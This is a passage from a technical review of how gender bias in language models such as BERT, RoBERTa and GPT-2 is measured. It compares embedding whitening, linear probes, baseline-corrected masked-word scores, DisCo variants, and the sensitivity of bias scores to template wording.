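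The result can also depend on the reference sample. *Zipfian Whitening* points out that most whitening methods implicitly treat all words as equally frequent, and finds that weighting words by their real frequency works better on standard tasks. For word2vec and GloVe, Ono and colleagues sampled from the vocabulary, so a rare word counted as much as a common one. They did not test other reference samples, or values other than 0.001 for the constant they add to the variances. They recommend reporting the scores from both before and after whitening. For BERT's science/arts test, this would mean reporting both 0.48 and 1.15, since it is unclear from the evidence which is closer to the truth.

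### Checking for anisotropy first

A tester can also check a model's geometry before trusting its scores. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe's ML-EAT (2024), a multilevel version of the association test, includes a diagnostic that flags highly anisotropic models. It also breaks the effect size down into separate associations between each target group and each attribute group.

In the example where every word has a third entry of 3, d is 1.76 with or without that entry, but the average cosines differ. With the entry, science words have an average cosine of 0.988 with "he" and 0.944 with "she", and arts words have the reverse. A tester who looked at these averages would see that all the words are similar to each other and that the large effect size comes from small differences.

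ML-EAT does not correct the scores, and a warning about anisotropy does not show whether a score is too high, too low or unaffected. The results for RoBERTa and word2vec also suggest that average similarity alone does not predict which scores whitening will change. Repeating the test after standardization or whitening shows directly whether a result depends on the geometry.

### Probes as an alternative to cosines

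A linear probe doesn't use cosines. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each dimension, so a rogue dimension unrelated to gender should get little weight. But probes can fail for other reasons. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, developed a theory of these failures and tested it on BERT and five generative models.

Hai and Li measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen sentence from one gender group a higher score than one from the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC for BERT was 1.000. When only 30% did, it fell to 0.671. The other 70% used neutral words such as "person" and were given random gender labels.

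Most of this drop is unavoidable. If a share α of the sentences contains a marker and the model separates the marked sentences clearly, the best possible AUC is about

AUC = 1/2 + α(2 − α)/2

With α = 0.3, 51% of random sentence pairs contain at least one marker, and an ideal probe ranks these pairs correctly. It ranks the other 49% correctly half the time, by chance, so its AUC is 0.755. The BERT probe stayed below this limit because it had only 300 training sentences.

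The theory also gives a detection threshold. With 300 sentences, about 5% to 6% of them need a gender marker before even an ideal probe can reliably do better than chance. Quadrupling the number of sentences would halve that share. Below the threshold, a score near 0.5 is not evidence for or against bias in the model, and Hai and Li recommend calling such a test "underpowered".

A high score is not proof of bias either, because a probe that separates "man" from "woman" may detect only factual gender. Hai and Li came closer to testing for stereotypes in another experiment, where they applied the probe trained on marked sentences to 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations. For BERT, the probe separated male-stereotyped from female-stereotyped occupations with an AUC of 0.818. BERT's vectors for these sentences therefore lean towards the stereotypical gender even though the text gives no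 gender, but 16 occupations are a small sample.

The probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. Hai and Li tested every layer of BERT and the smallest GPT-2 on the mixture of marked and neutral sentences, and the final layer was never the best. The best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.06 higher than the final layer's, with larger gains for BERT than for GPT-2. The best layer was often one of the first two, where information about individual words is strongest.

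Under the theory, a linear probe can also underestimate how far apart the male and female sentences are if their vectors lie on a curved surface, because the probe measures separation in a straight line rather than along the surface. Hai and Li confirmed this on artificial data, but their estimates of curvature were too imprecise for them to measure the effect in real models.

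## How is bias read from masked-word predictions, and against what baseline?

Masked-word tests measure bias from BERT's word predictions rather than from the geometry of its vectors. These predictions can reflect a general preference for "he" as well as the occupation in the sentence, so the tester has to decide whether to correct for that preference.

### The baseline-corrected score

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction that several later studies adopted. In their terms, the pronouns are the targets and the occupation is the attribute. The procedure has four steps:

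1. Give BERT the sentence "[MASK] is a programmer" and record the probability of "he".
2. Hide the occupation too, as in "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and record the probability of "he" at the first position. This is the baseline.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the natural logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result.

corrected score = ln(P("he" with "programmer") / P("he" with the occupation hidden)) − ln(P("she" with "programmer") / P("she" with the occupation hidden))

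A positive score means that "programmer" raises the probability of "he" more than that of "she". BERT may favour "he" because of the sentence structure alone, so Kurita and colleagues used a baseline to isolate the effect of the occupation.

The "[MASK] is a doctor" example from the first section shows how much the baseline matters. BERT gave "he" a probability of 62% and "she" 32%, so the raw log ratio is ln(0.62 / 0.32) = 0.66, which leans male. The two pairs of baselines in this table are invented for illustration.

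| Invented baseline for "he" | Invented baseline for "she" | Change for "he" | Change for "she" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | ln(0.62 / 0.70) = −0.12 | ln(0.32 / 0.15) = 0.76 | −0.88 |
| 40% | 35% | ln(0.62 / 0.40) = 0.44 | ln(0.32 / 0.35) = −0.09 | 0.53 |

With the first pair, "doctor" makes "he" slightly less likely and "she" more than twice as likely, so the corrected score leans female. With the second pair, the score leans male, even though BERT's predictions for the doctor sentence are the same in both cases.

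The raw ratio shows which pronoun BERT gives the higher probability in a sentence about a doctor, while the corrected score shows whether the word "doctor" itself shifts the prediction towards one gender. If all of BERT's predictions came from one consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule would make the corrected score equal to ln(P("doctor" after "he") / P("doctor" after "she")), which measures how much more strongly BERT associates being a doctor with men than with women. BERT's predictions do not have to be consistent in this way, so the corrected score can differ from this log ratio.

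The correction can change whether an occupation leans male at all, but not how it compares with other occupations in the same template. Hiding "doctor" and hiding "nurse" both leave "[MASK] is a [MASK]", so the tester subtracts the same amount from both scores. Job titles that BERT splits into several tokens are an exception. "Kindergarten teacher" needs at least two masks, so its baseline comes from a different sentence.

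### Comparison with WEAT on BERT

Kurita and colleagues compared their score with WEAT, using the word lists for careers, maths and science. They put the words into templates such as "[TARGET] likes [ATTRIBUTE]" and calculated an effect size from the corrected scores in the same way as WEAT does from cosines. These are the gender results, with an asterisk for significance at the 1% level:

| Test | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Corrected score on BERT |
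|---|---|---|---|
| Career/family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Maths/arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Science/arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

Kurita and colleagues found no significant bias in BERT with WEAT, while their new score was significant on every test. They concluded that their method is more sensitive. The career/family result supports this, but for science and arts the two effect sizes are almost the same and only the significance differs. The permutation tests also do not seem comparable, since an effect size of 0.85 is significant for the new score but 1.06 is not for GloVe. This suggests that the new test had more items to shuffle.

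Kurita and colleagues also replaced the original target words with "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women", because many of the originals made the templates ungrammatical. Part of the gain may come from these better test words. Probably none of it comes from the baseline, which cancels out when an effect size compares two groups of words in the same templates. The comparison is evidence for using probabilities instead of cosines, but not for the baseline correction.

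The baseline does matter in another of their experiments, which counted how many words leaned male. The share was 88.5% for job titles from the best-paid positions in a Maryland county government, 84.0% for technology skills, 80.0% for positive personality traits, and 78.9% for negative ones. A stereotype about men is unlikely to cover about four fifths of both positive and negative traits, so the correction seems to have left some of the general preference for "he" in place.

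One possible reason is that the second mask in the baseline sentence can stand for any word, not only a job or a trait. If other likely words in that position favour "she", they lower the baseline for "he", and most jobs and traits will seem to lean male. A baseline averaged over a broad list of occupations would avoid this, but the score would then depend on that list.

### When the preference for "he" is itself the bias

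In *RobBERT*, Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2020) took the opposite view of the baseline. They tested a Dutch model built like RoBERTa and compared how high it ranked "hij" (he) and "zij" (she) among its predictions. As a control, they used the Dutch for "[MASK] goes to a [profession]", in which the pronoun and the profession refer to different people. The model ranked "he" above "she" for every profession in this template, and the gap was unrelated to the profession's gender stereotype. In sentences where the pronoun did refer to the profession, the ranking followed the stereotype, but "he" still ranked above "she" for every profession except "actrice" (actress). They suspected that the training text contained more about men.

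In Dutch, grammar explains some of the association between pronouns and job titles, so the Dutch study did not count this association as bias. It did count the general preference for "he", which Kurita and colleagues' correction removes.

The two views diverged widely in a later experiment. In *FairDistillation*, Delobelle and Berendt (2022) equalized the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the Dutch model's predictions, then trained a smaller model to imitate them. They compared this model with RobBERTje, an ordinary smaller copy.

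| Dutch model | Average places "she" ranks behind "he" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| RobBERT (original) | 7.47 | 1.13 |
| RobBERTje (ordinary copy) | 6.66 | −0.45 |
| FairDistillation (equalised copy) | 3.98 | 1.14 |

Equalising the pronouns nearly halved the preference for "he" but left the corrected score unchanged. In the ordinary copy, the preference for "he" stayed almost the same but the corrected score changed sign. A tester who used only the ranking would call the equalised copy the least biased of the three, while one who used only the corrected score would see no improvement over the original. Delobelle and Berendt explain that their method corrects the baseline while still letting the context affect the prediction. Since the two figures can change independently, publishing only one can hide a change in the other.

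### Occupations from labour statistics, in English and German

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, used the corrected score to compare BERT with the workforce. They used US labour statistics for 2019 to choose 20 occupations in which 88% to 99% of workers were women, 20 in which at most 3.3% were, and 20 with a roughly even split. They combined these with 18 gendered words or phrases, such as "my mother", in five templates, including "[person] works as a [profession]" and "[person] wants to become a [profession]". This gave 5,400 sentences, which they also translated into German.

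They report the change from the baseline separately for female and male words. A value of 0.50 means the occupation makes the words about 1.6 times as likely, and −0.68 means it roughly halves their probability.

| Occupations | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
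| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the labour statistics. Subtracting the female value from the male one gives a corrected score of −1.18 for the mostly female occupations and 0.99 for the mostly male ones. The balanced occupations score 0.40, so BERT leans male even where men and women are equally common. Bartl and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that treats the default worker as male. It could also be the leftover preference that may have affected Kurita and colleagues' results, because the balanced group's score depends entirely on where the baseline lies. The gap of more than 2 between the mostly female and mostly male groups is much safer evidence, since a shift in the baseline would move both scores together.

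The scores for male words also vary less between groups than those for female words, and Bartl and colleagues suggest that male words have a more stable position in BERT. Part of the difference may be arithmetic if male words start from higher baseline probabilities, which leave less room to rise. A word with a baseline of 60% can score at most ln(1 / 0.60) = 0.51, while a word at 10% can score up to 2.3.

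Bartl and colleagues then trained the English model further on gender-swapped Wikipedia passages. The corrected score fell from 0.99 to 0.08 for the mostly male occupations and rose from −1.18 to −0.50 for the mostly female ones. These scores are ratios to a baseline, so one cannot tell from them whether the model's general preference for male words also changed.

#### Why the German scores are confounded

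The German scores are nearly identical for all three groups of occupations, although the share of women in them ranges from under 1% to almost 99%. The scores therefore do not measure stereotypes about particular jobs.

The cause is grammatical gender. The English test uses "firefighter" with both "my mother" and "my father", but the German test uses "Feuerwehrfrau" for a woman and a different form for a man. When the tester hides "Mutter" (mother) but leaves "Feuerwehrfrau" in the sentence, the job title shows that the hidden word refers to a woman. Hiding the job title as well removes that clue. The score therefore mostly measures how much the clue helps the model predict the hidden word, which has little to do with whether people think of firefighters as men.

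Female forms of German job titles make female person words about eight times as likely as the baseline, while male forms make male person words about four times as likely. Bartl and colleagues attribute the difference to the female ending, usually "-in", which clearly marks gender, while the masculine form is the unmarked default. Reading the German scores like the English ones would suggest that BERT associates women more strongly than men with every kind of work, including roofing and plumbing.

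A German test could use the masculine job title for both sexes, as Klein and colleagues did with unmarked forms in part of their Dutch experiment. The title would then be the same in both sentences, but it would not be neutral. Klein and colleagues note that relatively few job titles are clearly gender-neutral even in Dutch, where grammatical gender is fading.

#### Averaging over occupations

Summarizing a whole model in one score requires choosing between signed and absolute values. A signed average shows whether the model leans male or female overall, while an absolute average shows how far typical occupations are from neutral. The signed average of the three English corrected scores (−1.18, 0.40 and 0.99) is 0.07, because the male and female stereotypes cancel out. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, used the same English sentences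 and reported an average bias of 1.33 for BERT. Their formula shows a signed difference between the male and female associations, but they probably averaged the absolute values, since only 5% of their sentence pairs scored below 0.1. That would be very unlikely if female-leaning pairs counted as negative.

### DisCo and the words it counts

The tests so far hide the gendered word. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, hide the other word instead. Their measure, Discovery of Correlations (DisCo), uses templates such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college". A tester fills the first slot with many male and female names and lets BERT fill the second. The calculation then has three steps:

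1. Keep the three most probable words for each name.
2. Use a chi-squared test to check, for each of these words, whether BERT supplies it significantly more often for one gender, with a stricter threshold to allow for the large number of tests.
3. Count the significant words and average the count over the templates.

DisCo needs no separate baseline because it compares the predictions for female names with those for male names. A general preference for "he" does not affect the score, since the tester supplies the gender. The tester also does not need to list stereotyped words in advance. Webster and colleagues found that "art" and "music" were gendered as subjects of study, and "play", "cook" and "read" as activities.

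The smaller BERT model averaged 3.7 gendered words per template with first names, but only 0.8 with noun phrases such as "the poetess". The larger ALBERT model scored 3.1 with names and 0.0 with noun phrases, so whether it appears biased depends on which words are used. Chance does not explain the high scores for names, because Webster and colleagues got scores of only 0.0 or 0.1 when they grouped the names and phrases at random instead of by gender.

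#### Top three or a probability threshold

Webster and colleagues kept only three words because the shape of the probability distribution varies greatly between models. Lauscher and colleagues instead kept every word with a probability above 10%, arguing that retrieving more words gives a more accurate estimate. At most nine words can pass that threshold, and sometimes fewer than three do.

In an invented example, a confident model predicts "law" with 90% probability for both John and Veronica. Its second choice is "history" for John and "art" for Veronica, each at 1%. The top-three rule keeps "history" and "art", and counts both as gendered if the pattern repeats across many names. The threshold keeps only "law", so it shows no difference. A less confident model's first choices might be "law" for John and "art" for Veronica, each at 9%. The top-three rule would record this much larger difference,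 but the threshold would discard both words.

Lauscher and colleagues also replaced the count of significant words with two new formulas: the share of candidate words that the male and female versions of a sentence have in common, and the average difference between the candidates' probabilities.

These changes can reverse a conclusion. Webster and colleagues trained a version of the larger BERT with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Its DisCo score with names was 0.7, a large improvement on the ordinary model's 3.4. Lauscher and colleagues tested the same dropout model and found it more gendered than BERT. Its male and female candidates overlapped by 64%, compared with 81% for BERT, and the probability difference was 0.94, compared with 0.51.

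The comparison model was the smaller BERT, but size probably isn't the main reason for the reversal, because the two sizes had similar scores in the original test (3.7 and 3.4). The selection rule, the formula and the name lists all changed together, so the results do not show which of them caused it.

Other researchers have changed DisCo further. Delobelle and Berendt found no significant words at all with the original procedure, so they measured differences in probability instead, which can be negative. *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1, and prefers names because nouns and pronouns can be gender-neutral in some languages. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) counts predictions that the two groups do not share. All of these scores for BERT go by the name DisCo:

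| Study | What the score measures | Score for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues | Significant words per template, names | 3.7 |
| Webster and colleagues | Significant words per template, noun phrases | 0.8 |
| Lauscher and colleagues | Share of candidates in common (higher is less biased) | 0.81 |
| Lauscher and colleagues | Difference in probabilities | 0.51 |
| Delobelle and Berendt | Signed difference in probabilities | −0.48 |
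| *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* | Predictions not shared, names | 0.80 |
| *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* | Predictions not shared, gendered nouns | 0.62 |

The score of 0.81 indicates that the predictions mostly overlap, and the score of 0.80 indicates that they mostly differ, even though the two numbers are nearly equal.

### Four kinds of encoder, before and after retraining

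In November 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* went back to hiding the gendered word, but without a baseline. Its score uses 60 occupations and 51 sentence frames, such as "[MASK] dreams of being a good [occupation]":

score = the mean over all occupations of | the mean over all sentences of log₂(P("he") / P("she")) |

A score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other. The absolute value stops male and female leanings from cancelling out across occupations, but they can still cancel out across sentences for the same occupation.

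The study ran separate tests for "he" and "she", "his" and "her", and male and female first names. It then continued training some of the models on news sentences that contained one of the 60 occupations and on a gender-swapped copy of each sentence. An arrow shows the change after this retraining.

| Model | He/she | His/her | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1.27 → 0.08 | 2.51 → 0.36 | 1.37 → 0.44 |
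| BERT, larger | 1.98 → 0.15 | 2.55 → 0.47 | 1.82 → 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1.64 | 1.58 | not tested |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.79 | 1.81 | not tested |
| ALBERT, smaller | 0.62 | 2.58 | not tested |
| ALBERT, larger | 0.25 | 2.26 | not tested |

Retraining also brought all three of DistilBERT's scores below 0.5. The study did not retrain RoBERTa or ALBERT, because many of the occupations and names are not whole words in their vocabularies.

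The ranking of the models depends on the pronouns. With "he" and "she", the smaller RoBERTa looks far more biased than the smaller ALBERT (1.64 and 0.62), but with "his" and "her", the smaller RoBERTa has the lowest score of all seven models and the smaller ALBERT has the highest. The study concludes that bias affects possessive pronouns more, which may be true, but the two tests also use different sentences, such as "[MASK] dream is to become a full-time [occupation]" for "his" and "her". Without a baseline, a general preference for "his" in such sentences would raise the score for every occupation.

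The same uncertainty applies to every score before retraining. A score of about 1.27 could come from a model with a general male preference and no occupational stereotypes, where "he" is 2.4 times as likely as "she" for all 60 occupations. It could also come from a model with strong stereotypes and no general preference, where half the occupations favour "he" by that factor and the other half favour "she" by the same factor. Publishing the average both with and without the absolute value would distinguish these cases.

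A score close to zero is easier to interpret because it means that neither a general preference nor a difference between occupations remains on average across the sentences. The drop to 0.08 for the smaller BERT is therefore a real change in its predictions for these sentences. It is less clear how far this change extends, because the retraining used the same 60 occupations as the test and the study trained a separate copy of the model for each pair of gendered terms. Testing the retrained models on occupations outside the new training text would show whether they had become more neutral about work in general or only about the listed jobs.

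## What happens when test sentences are reworded but keep their meaning?

SEAT's neutral templates have almost no content, and scores from different templates often correlate weakly. Many other bias tests use sentences with a clear meaning, such as "My sister made me feel angry". A reliable bias score should stay about the same when such a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.

### Small edits on four tasks

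In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh took 14 templates from published bias tests and reworded them by hand into 90 new versions. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, replaced words with synonyms, altered the punctuation or added phrases. A small group of language-processing experts then voted on which versions to keep. The study tested the smaller version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned separately for three of the four tasks.

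| Task | Original template | One of the rewordings | Number of rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | [person] made me feel [emotion] | I felt [emotion] because of [person] | 40 |
| Inference | A [subject] [verb] a [object] | A [object] was [verb] by a [subject] | 3 |
| Toxicity | [name] is a [adjective] [identity] | [name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity] | 43 |
| Masked prediction | [gendered word] is [trait] | [gendered word] was [trait] | 4 |

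The sentiment test compared how positive the model rated sentences that differed only in gender, such as "my son" and "my daughter". The model rated the male versions significantly higher in six of the seven original templates, with no significant difference in the seventh. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the original result: in nine the difference was no longer significant, in three it became significant, and in one it reversed direction. This count somewhat overstates the instability, because a small change in a score can move it across a significance threshold.

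In the inference task, the model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A doctor buying a bagel neither implies nor rules out that a woman bought one, so the correct label is always "neutral". With the original template, the model labeled pairs "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones, but with the passive version it did so 17.5 points more often.

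Seshadri and colleagues report an 81% reduction in bias on this task, based on the average probability of "neutral". By that measure, the gap between female and male words shrank from −0.037 to 0.007. Counting "neutral" answers instead gives a 75% reduction. Both reductions use gaps averaged over the three rewordings, and these averages are small at least partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The passive version on its own has a larger gap than the original.

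For masked prediction, they used the baseline-corrected score of Kurita and colleagues and counted how many personality traits leaned male.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "is" (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "was" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "can be described as" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The rise from 21.1% to 55.3%, an increase of 162%, is the largest change in the study. An even split would be 50%, so the average went from a clear female lean to near balance, and the rise does not mean that bias increased. The results for individual templates are more worrying, because a tester who wrote "was" would conclude that RoBERTa links most traits with men, while one who wrote "can be described as" would conclude that it links nearly all of them with women.

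The toxicity test covers many identity groups, not only gender. Differences between groups in how often the classifier flagged harmless text fell by 25%, while differences in how often it missed toxic text rose by 127%.

Some of the edits slightly change the meaning as well as the wording. For example, one turns "[person] feels [emotion]" into a sentence about a person dealing with a difficult or pleasant situation. Seshadri and colleagues required only that the versions have similar meanings. Switching from active to passive is a better test of the effect of wording alone, and it produced one of the clearest reversals.

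### Reworded benchmarks and the ranking of models

Developers often use bias benchmarks to choose between models, so it matters whether rewording changes how the models rank. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* using Winogender, a coreference benchmark with 120 templates. Each template contains a person identified by occupation, a second person and a pronoun, as in "The supervisor gave the employee feedback on his stellar performance." The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model links "he" to one person and "she" to the other.

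They made seven new versions by replacing words with near-synonyms ("amazing" for "stellar"), adding an adjective, or adding a clause such as "who just returned from the beach". These are the scores for the original and four of the new versions:

| Version | SpanBERT | Longformer | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
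| Synonyms | 7.9 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 |
| Clause after the second person | 10.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 23.5 |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The first two systems use encoders, and UnifiedQA answers questions by generating text. On the original sentences, the base version of UnifiedQA looks slightly more biased than the large one. In six of the seven new versions, the large one looks more biased, sometimes by a wide margin. SpanBERT looks less biased than Longformer on the original sentences but more biased in two of the new versions.

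Larger differences between models were more consistent across rewordings. SpanBERT, Longformer and the small UnifiedQA scored below the other two models in all eight versions. The benchmark is also small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 240 sentence pairs, so SpanBERT's rise from 5.8% to 10.3% means its answers differed in about 25 pairs instead of 14.

Selvam and colleagues chose edits that should not affect gender bias, but their list of adjectives includes "beautiful", "gentle" and "aggressive", which carry gender stereotypes. The clauses they added are more neutral, and they moved the scores about as much as the adjectives did.

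The second benchmark, BiasNLI, uses the inference template that Seshadri and colleagues reworded. Its score is the percentage of "neutral" answers, so a higher score means less bias. When Selvam and colleagues negated both sentences ("did not buy" instead of "bought"), the score fell from 41.6 to 13.4 for a model based on ELMo and rose from 15.3 to 20.0 for a RoBERTa model. The ELMo model went from looking much less biased than the RoBERTa model to looking more biased. On this scale, the drop in the ELMo model's score is an increase in bias, although the paper's text describes it as a reduction.

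Negation may have exposed a weakness in language understanding rather than a gender stereotype. The score counts every wrong answer as bias, whether the sentence mentions a man or a woman, so a model that mishandles "not" will look more biased. Seshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the answers for female and male words.

In another test, Selvam and colleagues left the sentences unchanged and drew 100 random samples, each containing a tenth of the benchmark's 164 occupations. The scores of ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the ELMo model overlapped so much that their ranking often depended on the sample. Scores varied less when the samples contained a quarter or half of the occupations.

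### Sentences from Wikipedia

*Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) tests GPT-2, a generative model, with sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia to describe occupations. The researchers shortened each description, removed hints about the job title and added a linking word so that a pronoun could follow, as in "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". They compared these prompts with 17 templates such as "The tailor said that".

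Their score is the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, averaged over occupations. They also replaced the occupation in each template with "person".

| GPT-2 version | Wikipedia sentences | Templates | Templates with "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.051 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| Small | 0.060 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Medium | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| Large | 0.038 | 0.175 | 0.131 |

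Scores were 63% to 78% lower on the Wikipedia sentences. Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that scores on short templates reflect the model's default pronoun more than its associations with the occupation. The last column supports this, because more than half of the template score remained when the sentence mentioned no occupation.

The Wikipedia score is not necessarily more accurate, as Alnegheimish and colleagues warn. Their prompts are edited definitions, a narrow kind of natural text that people rarely use to refer to a particular tailor.

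### Why the wording changes the score

#### Pronouns become more or less likely

Part of the effect comes from measuring bias as the difference between two probabilities, which depends on how likely *any* pronoun is at that point in the sentence. Alnegheimish and colleagues also published the ratio of the two probabilities for each template, which depends much less on that likelihood.

| Templates | Difference between "he" and "she" | "He" divided by "she" |
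|---|---|---|
| "The _ wanted that" | 0.006 | 2.0 |
| "The _ slept because" | 0.132 | 1.9 |
| Average of the 6 ending in "that" | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| Average of the 11 ending in "because" | 0.167 | 2.5 |

Measured by the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities, "slept because" is 22 times as biased as "wanted that", but measured by their ratio, the two are almost equally biased. People rarely write "wanted that he", so both pronouns have a low probability there, which makes the difference small. Pronouns may also be less likely after the "where" that ends many of the Wikipedia prompts. Alnegheimish and colleagues do not give ratios for those prompts, so the lower scores could reflect either a weaker preference for "he" or lower probabilities for both pronouns.

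The same problem occurs with BERT. In *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models* (2021), BERT gives "He" a probability of 43.5% and "She" 19.5% in "[MASK] stands up next to someone." The ratio is 2.2, higher than the 1.9 for "[MASK] is a doctor.", but the difference is 24 points, smaller than the 30 for the doctor sentence. Which sentence looks more biased therefore depends on whether bias is measured as a ratio or a difference.

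#### Different wording calls up different training text

Using ratios does not fully solve the problem. Kurita and colleagues' ratio-based score corrects for the default pronoun, yet it changed drastically when Seshadri and colleagues replaced "is" with "was". Positive and negative traits moved together, which suggests that the new wording shifted most traits' scores in the same direction rather than changing a few particular stereotypes. If many traits score close to zero, even a small shift can move many of them across zero and greatly change the percentage that lean male.

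The shift may occur because different wordings are common in different kinds of text. For example, past-tense descriptions of people are typical of biographies and history books, where more of the subjects are men. None of these studies tested this by counting such sentences in the training data.

Selvam and colleagues suggest that coreference models also rely on cues that have little to do with stereotypes. A model may tend to link "she" to the nearest person, or "he" to the person who receives a warning. Adding a clause changes the distances between the pronoun and the people mentioned, and replacing "warned" with "cautioned" may remove the second cue. Either edit can change the bias score even though the model's gender associations for engineers and clients stay the same.

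#### Some sentences are unusual

A test sentence can also use wording that people rarely write. Writers often leave out a characteristic that readers will assume, which linguists call leaving it unmarked. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) argues that bias tests create an artefact when they name such a characteristic. Its main example is race. American texts are more likely to mention that a president is Black than that one is White, so "White president" is an unusual phrase.

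Kohankhaki and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and several generative models to classify sentiment, then inserted different racial terms into the same sentences. On one of their three datasets, most of the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentence said "White" than they did on average across all groups. The researchers attribute this result to the unusual wording rather than to prejudice against White people in the models.

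This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not measure how common the sentences were. It also doesn't explain why several models made similar errors on sentences about African Americans, whose race writers do tend to mention. Some of those errors may reflect real bias, but the test can't distinguish these from errors caused by the artefact.

Kohankhaki and colleagues cite the habit of writing "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. A test that compares "male CEO" with "female CEO" would therefore pair an unusual phrase with a common one. For nurses, "male nurse" would be the more common phrase, an example Bolukbasi and colleagues give. Also testing "CEO" and "nurse" without a gender word would help show how much of the difference comes from naming the gender. Tests that only swap "he" and "she" are probably less affected, because writers regularly use both pronouns.

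Natural sentences can have this problem too. One dataset in the race experiment adds a racial term to Alnegheimish and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, which produces sentences nobody would write in an encyclopedia, such as a definition of a White cartoonist.

### Do more varied templates solve the problem?

If single templates are unreliable, one remedy is to use many. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (2023) cites earlier evidence that bias scores are sensitive to tense and uses 156 test sentences for each of 314 US occupations. In *CALM*, Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023) also aimed for more variety, taking 224 templates from 16 existing datasets for question answering, sentiment analysis and inference. The templates range from 3 to 319 words, and the tester fills them with male, female and gender-neutral names, or with names typical of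 different racial groups.

Gupta and colleagues tested the benchmark on generative models, using edits similar to those of Selvam and colleagues. None of the five models' scores changed by more than 10%, and their ranking stayed the same. Random subsets of the prompts also gave similar results, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.7 for scores between about 14 and 27.

The comparison with Winogender, where one score rose by 77%, is not entirely fair because Gupta and colleagues report one combined score for all the edited versions, while Selvam and colleagues report each version separately. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the combined score. Still, the stability under random subsets is good evidence that a large and varied set of templates reduces noise.

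Results still vary widely between individual templates. For question answering with Llama-2-13B, one template gave 94% accuracy with male names and 78% with female names, while another gave 38% and 88%. Averaged over 92 templates, the accuracies were 83.9% and 84.8%. CALM's bias score averages the gap between the best and worst groups within each template, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. But chance differences between the lists of names also raise the score, even for an unbiased model.

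Averaging over more templates gives a more precise score, but only for the kind of template in the set, just as extra draws in CEAT make its score more precise only for one pool of comments. The 17 templates from Alnegheimish and colleagues have an average score of 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.065, which gives a standard error of about 0.016. A set of 1,000 templates would have a much smaller standard error, but its average would probably be near 0.167 if they all ended in "because" and near 0.064 if they all ended in "that". Neither average would show which kind of sentence matters for a particular use of the model.

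CALM's own results show how much this choice matters. These are the gender scores for two of its models:

| Model | Question answering | Inference | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 37.8 | 23.0 | 5.0 | 21.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.3 | 24.3 | 39.5 | 25.7 |

Llama-2-7B has the higher average because each task counts equally. If question answering counted twice, OPT-1.3B would have the higher score (25.9 compared with 22.6). A developer building a sentiment classifier would do better to use the sentiment column, ideally with scores measured on sentences like those the classifier will process.

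### Prompt wording in generative models

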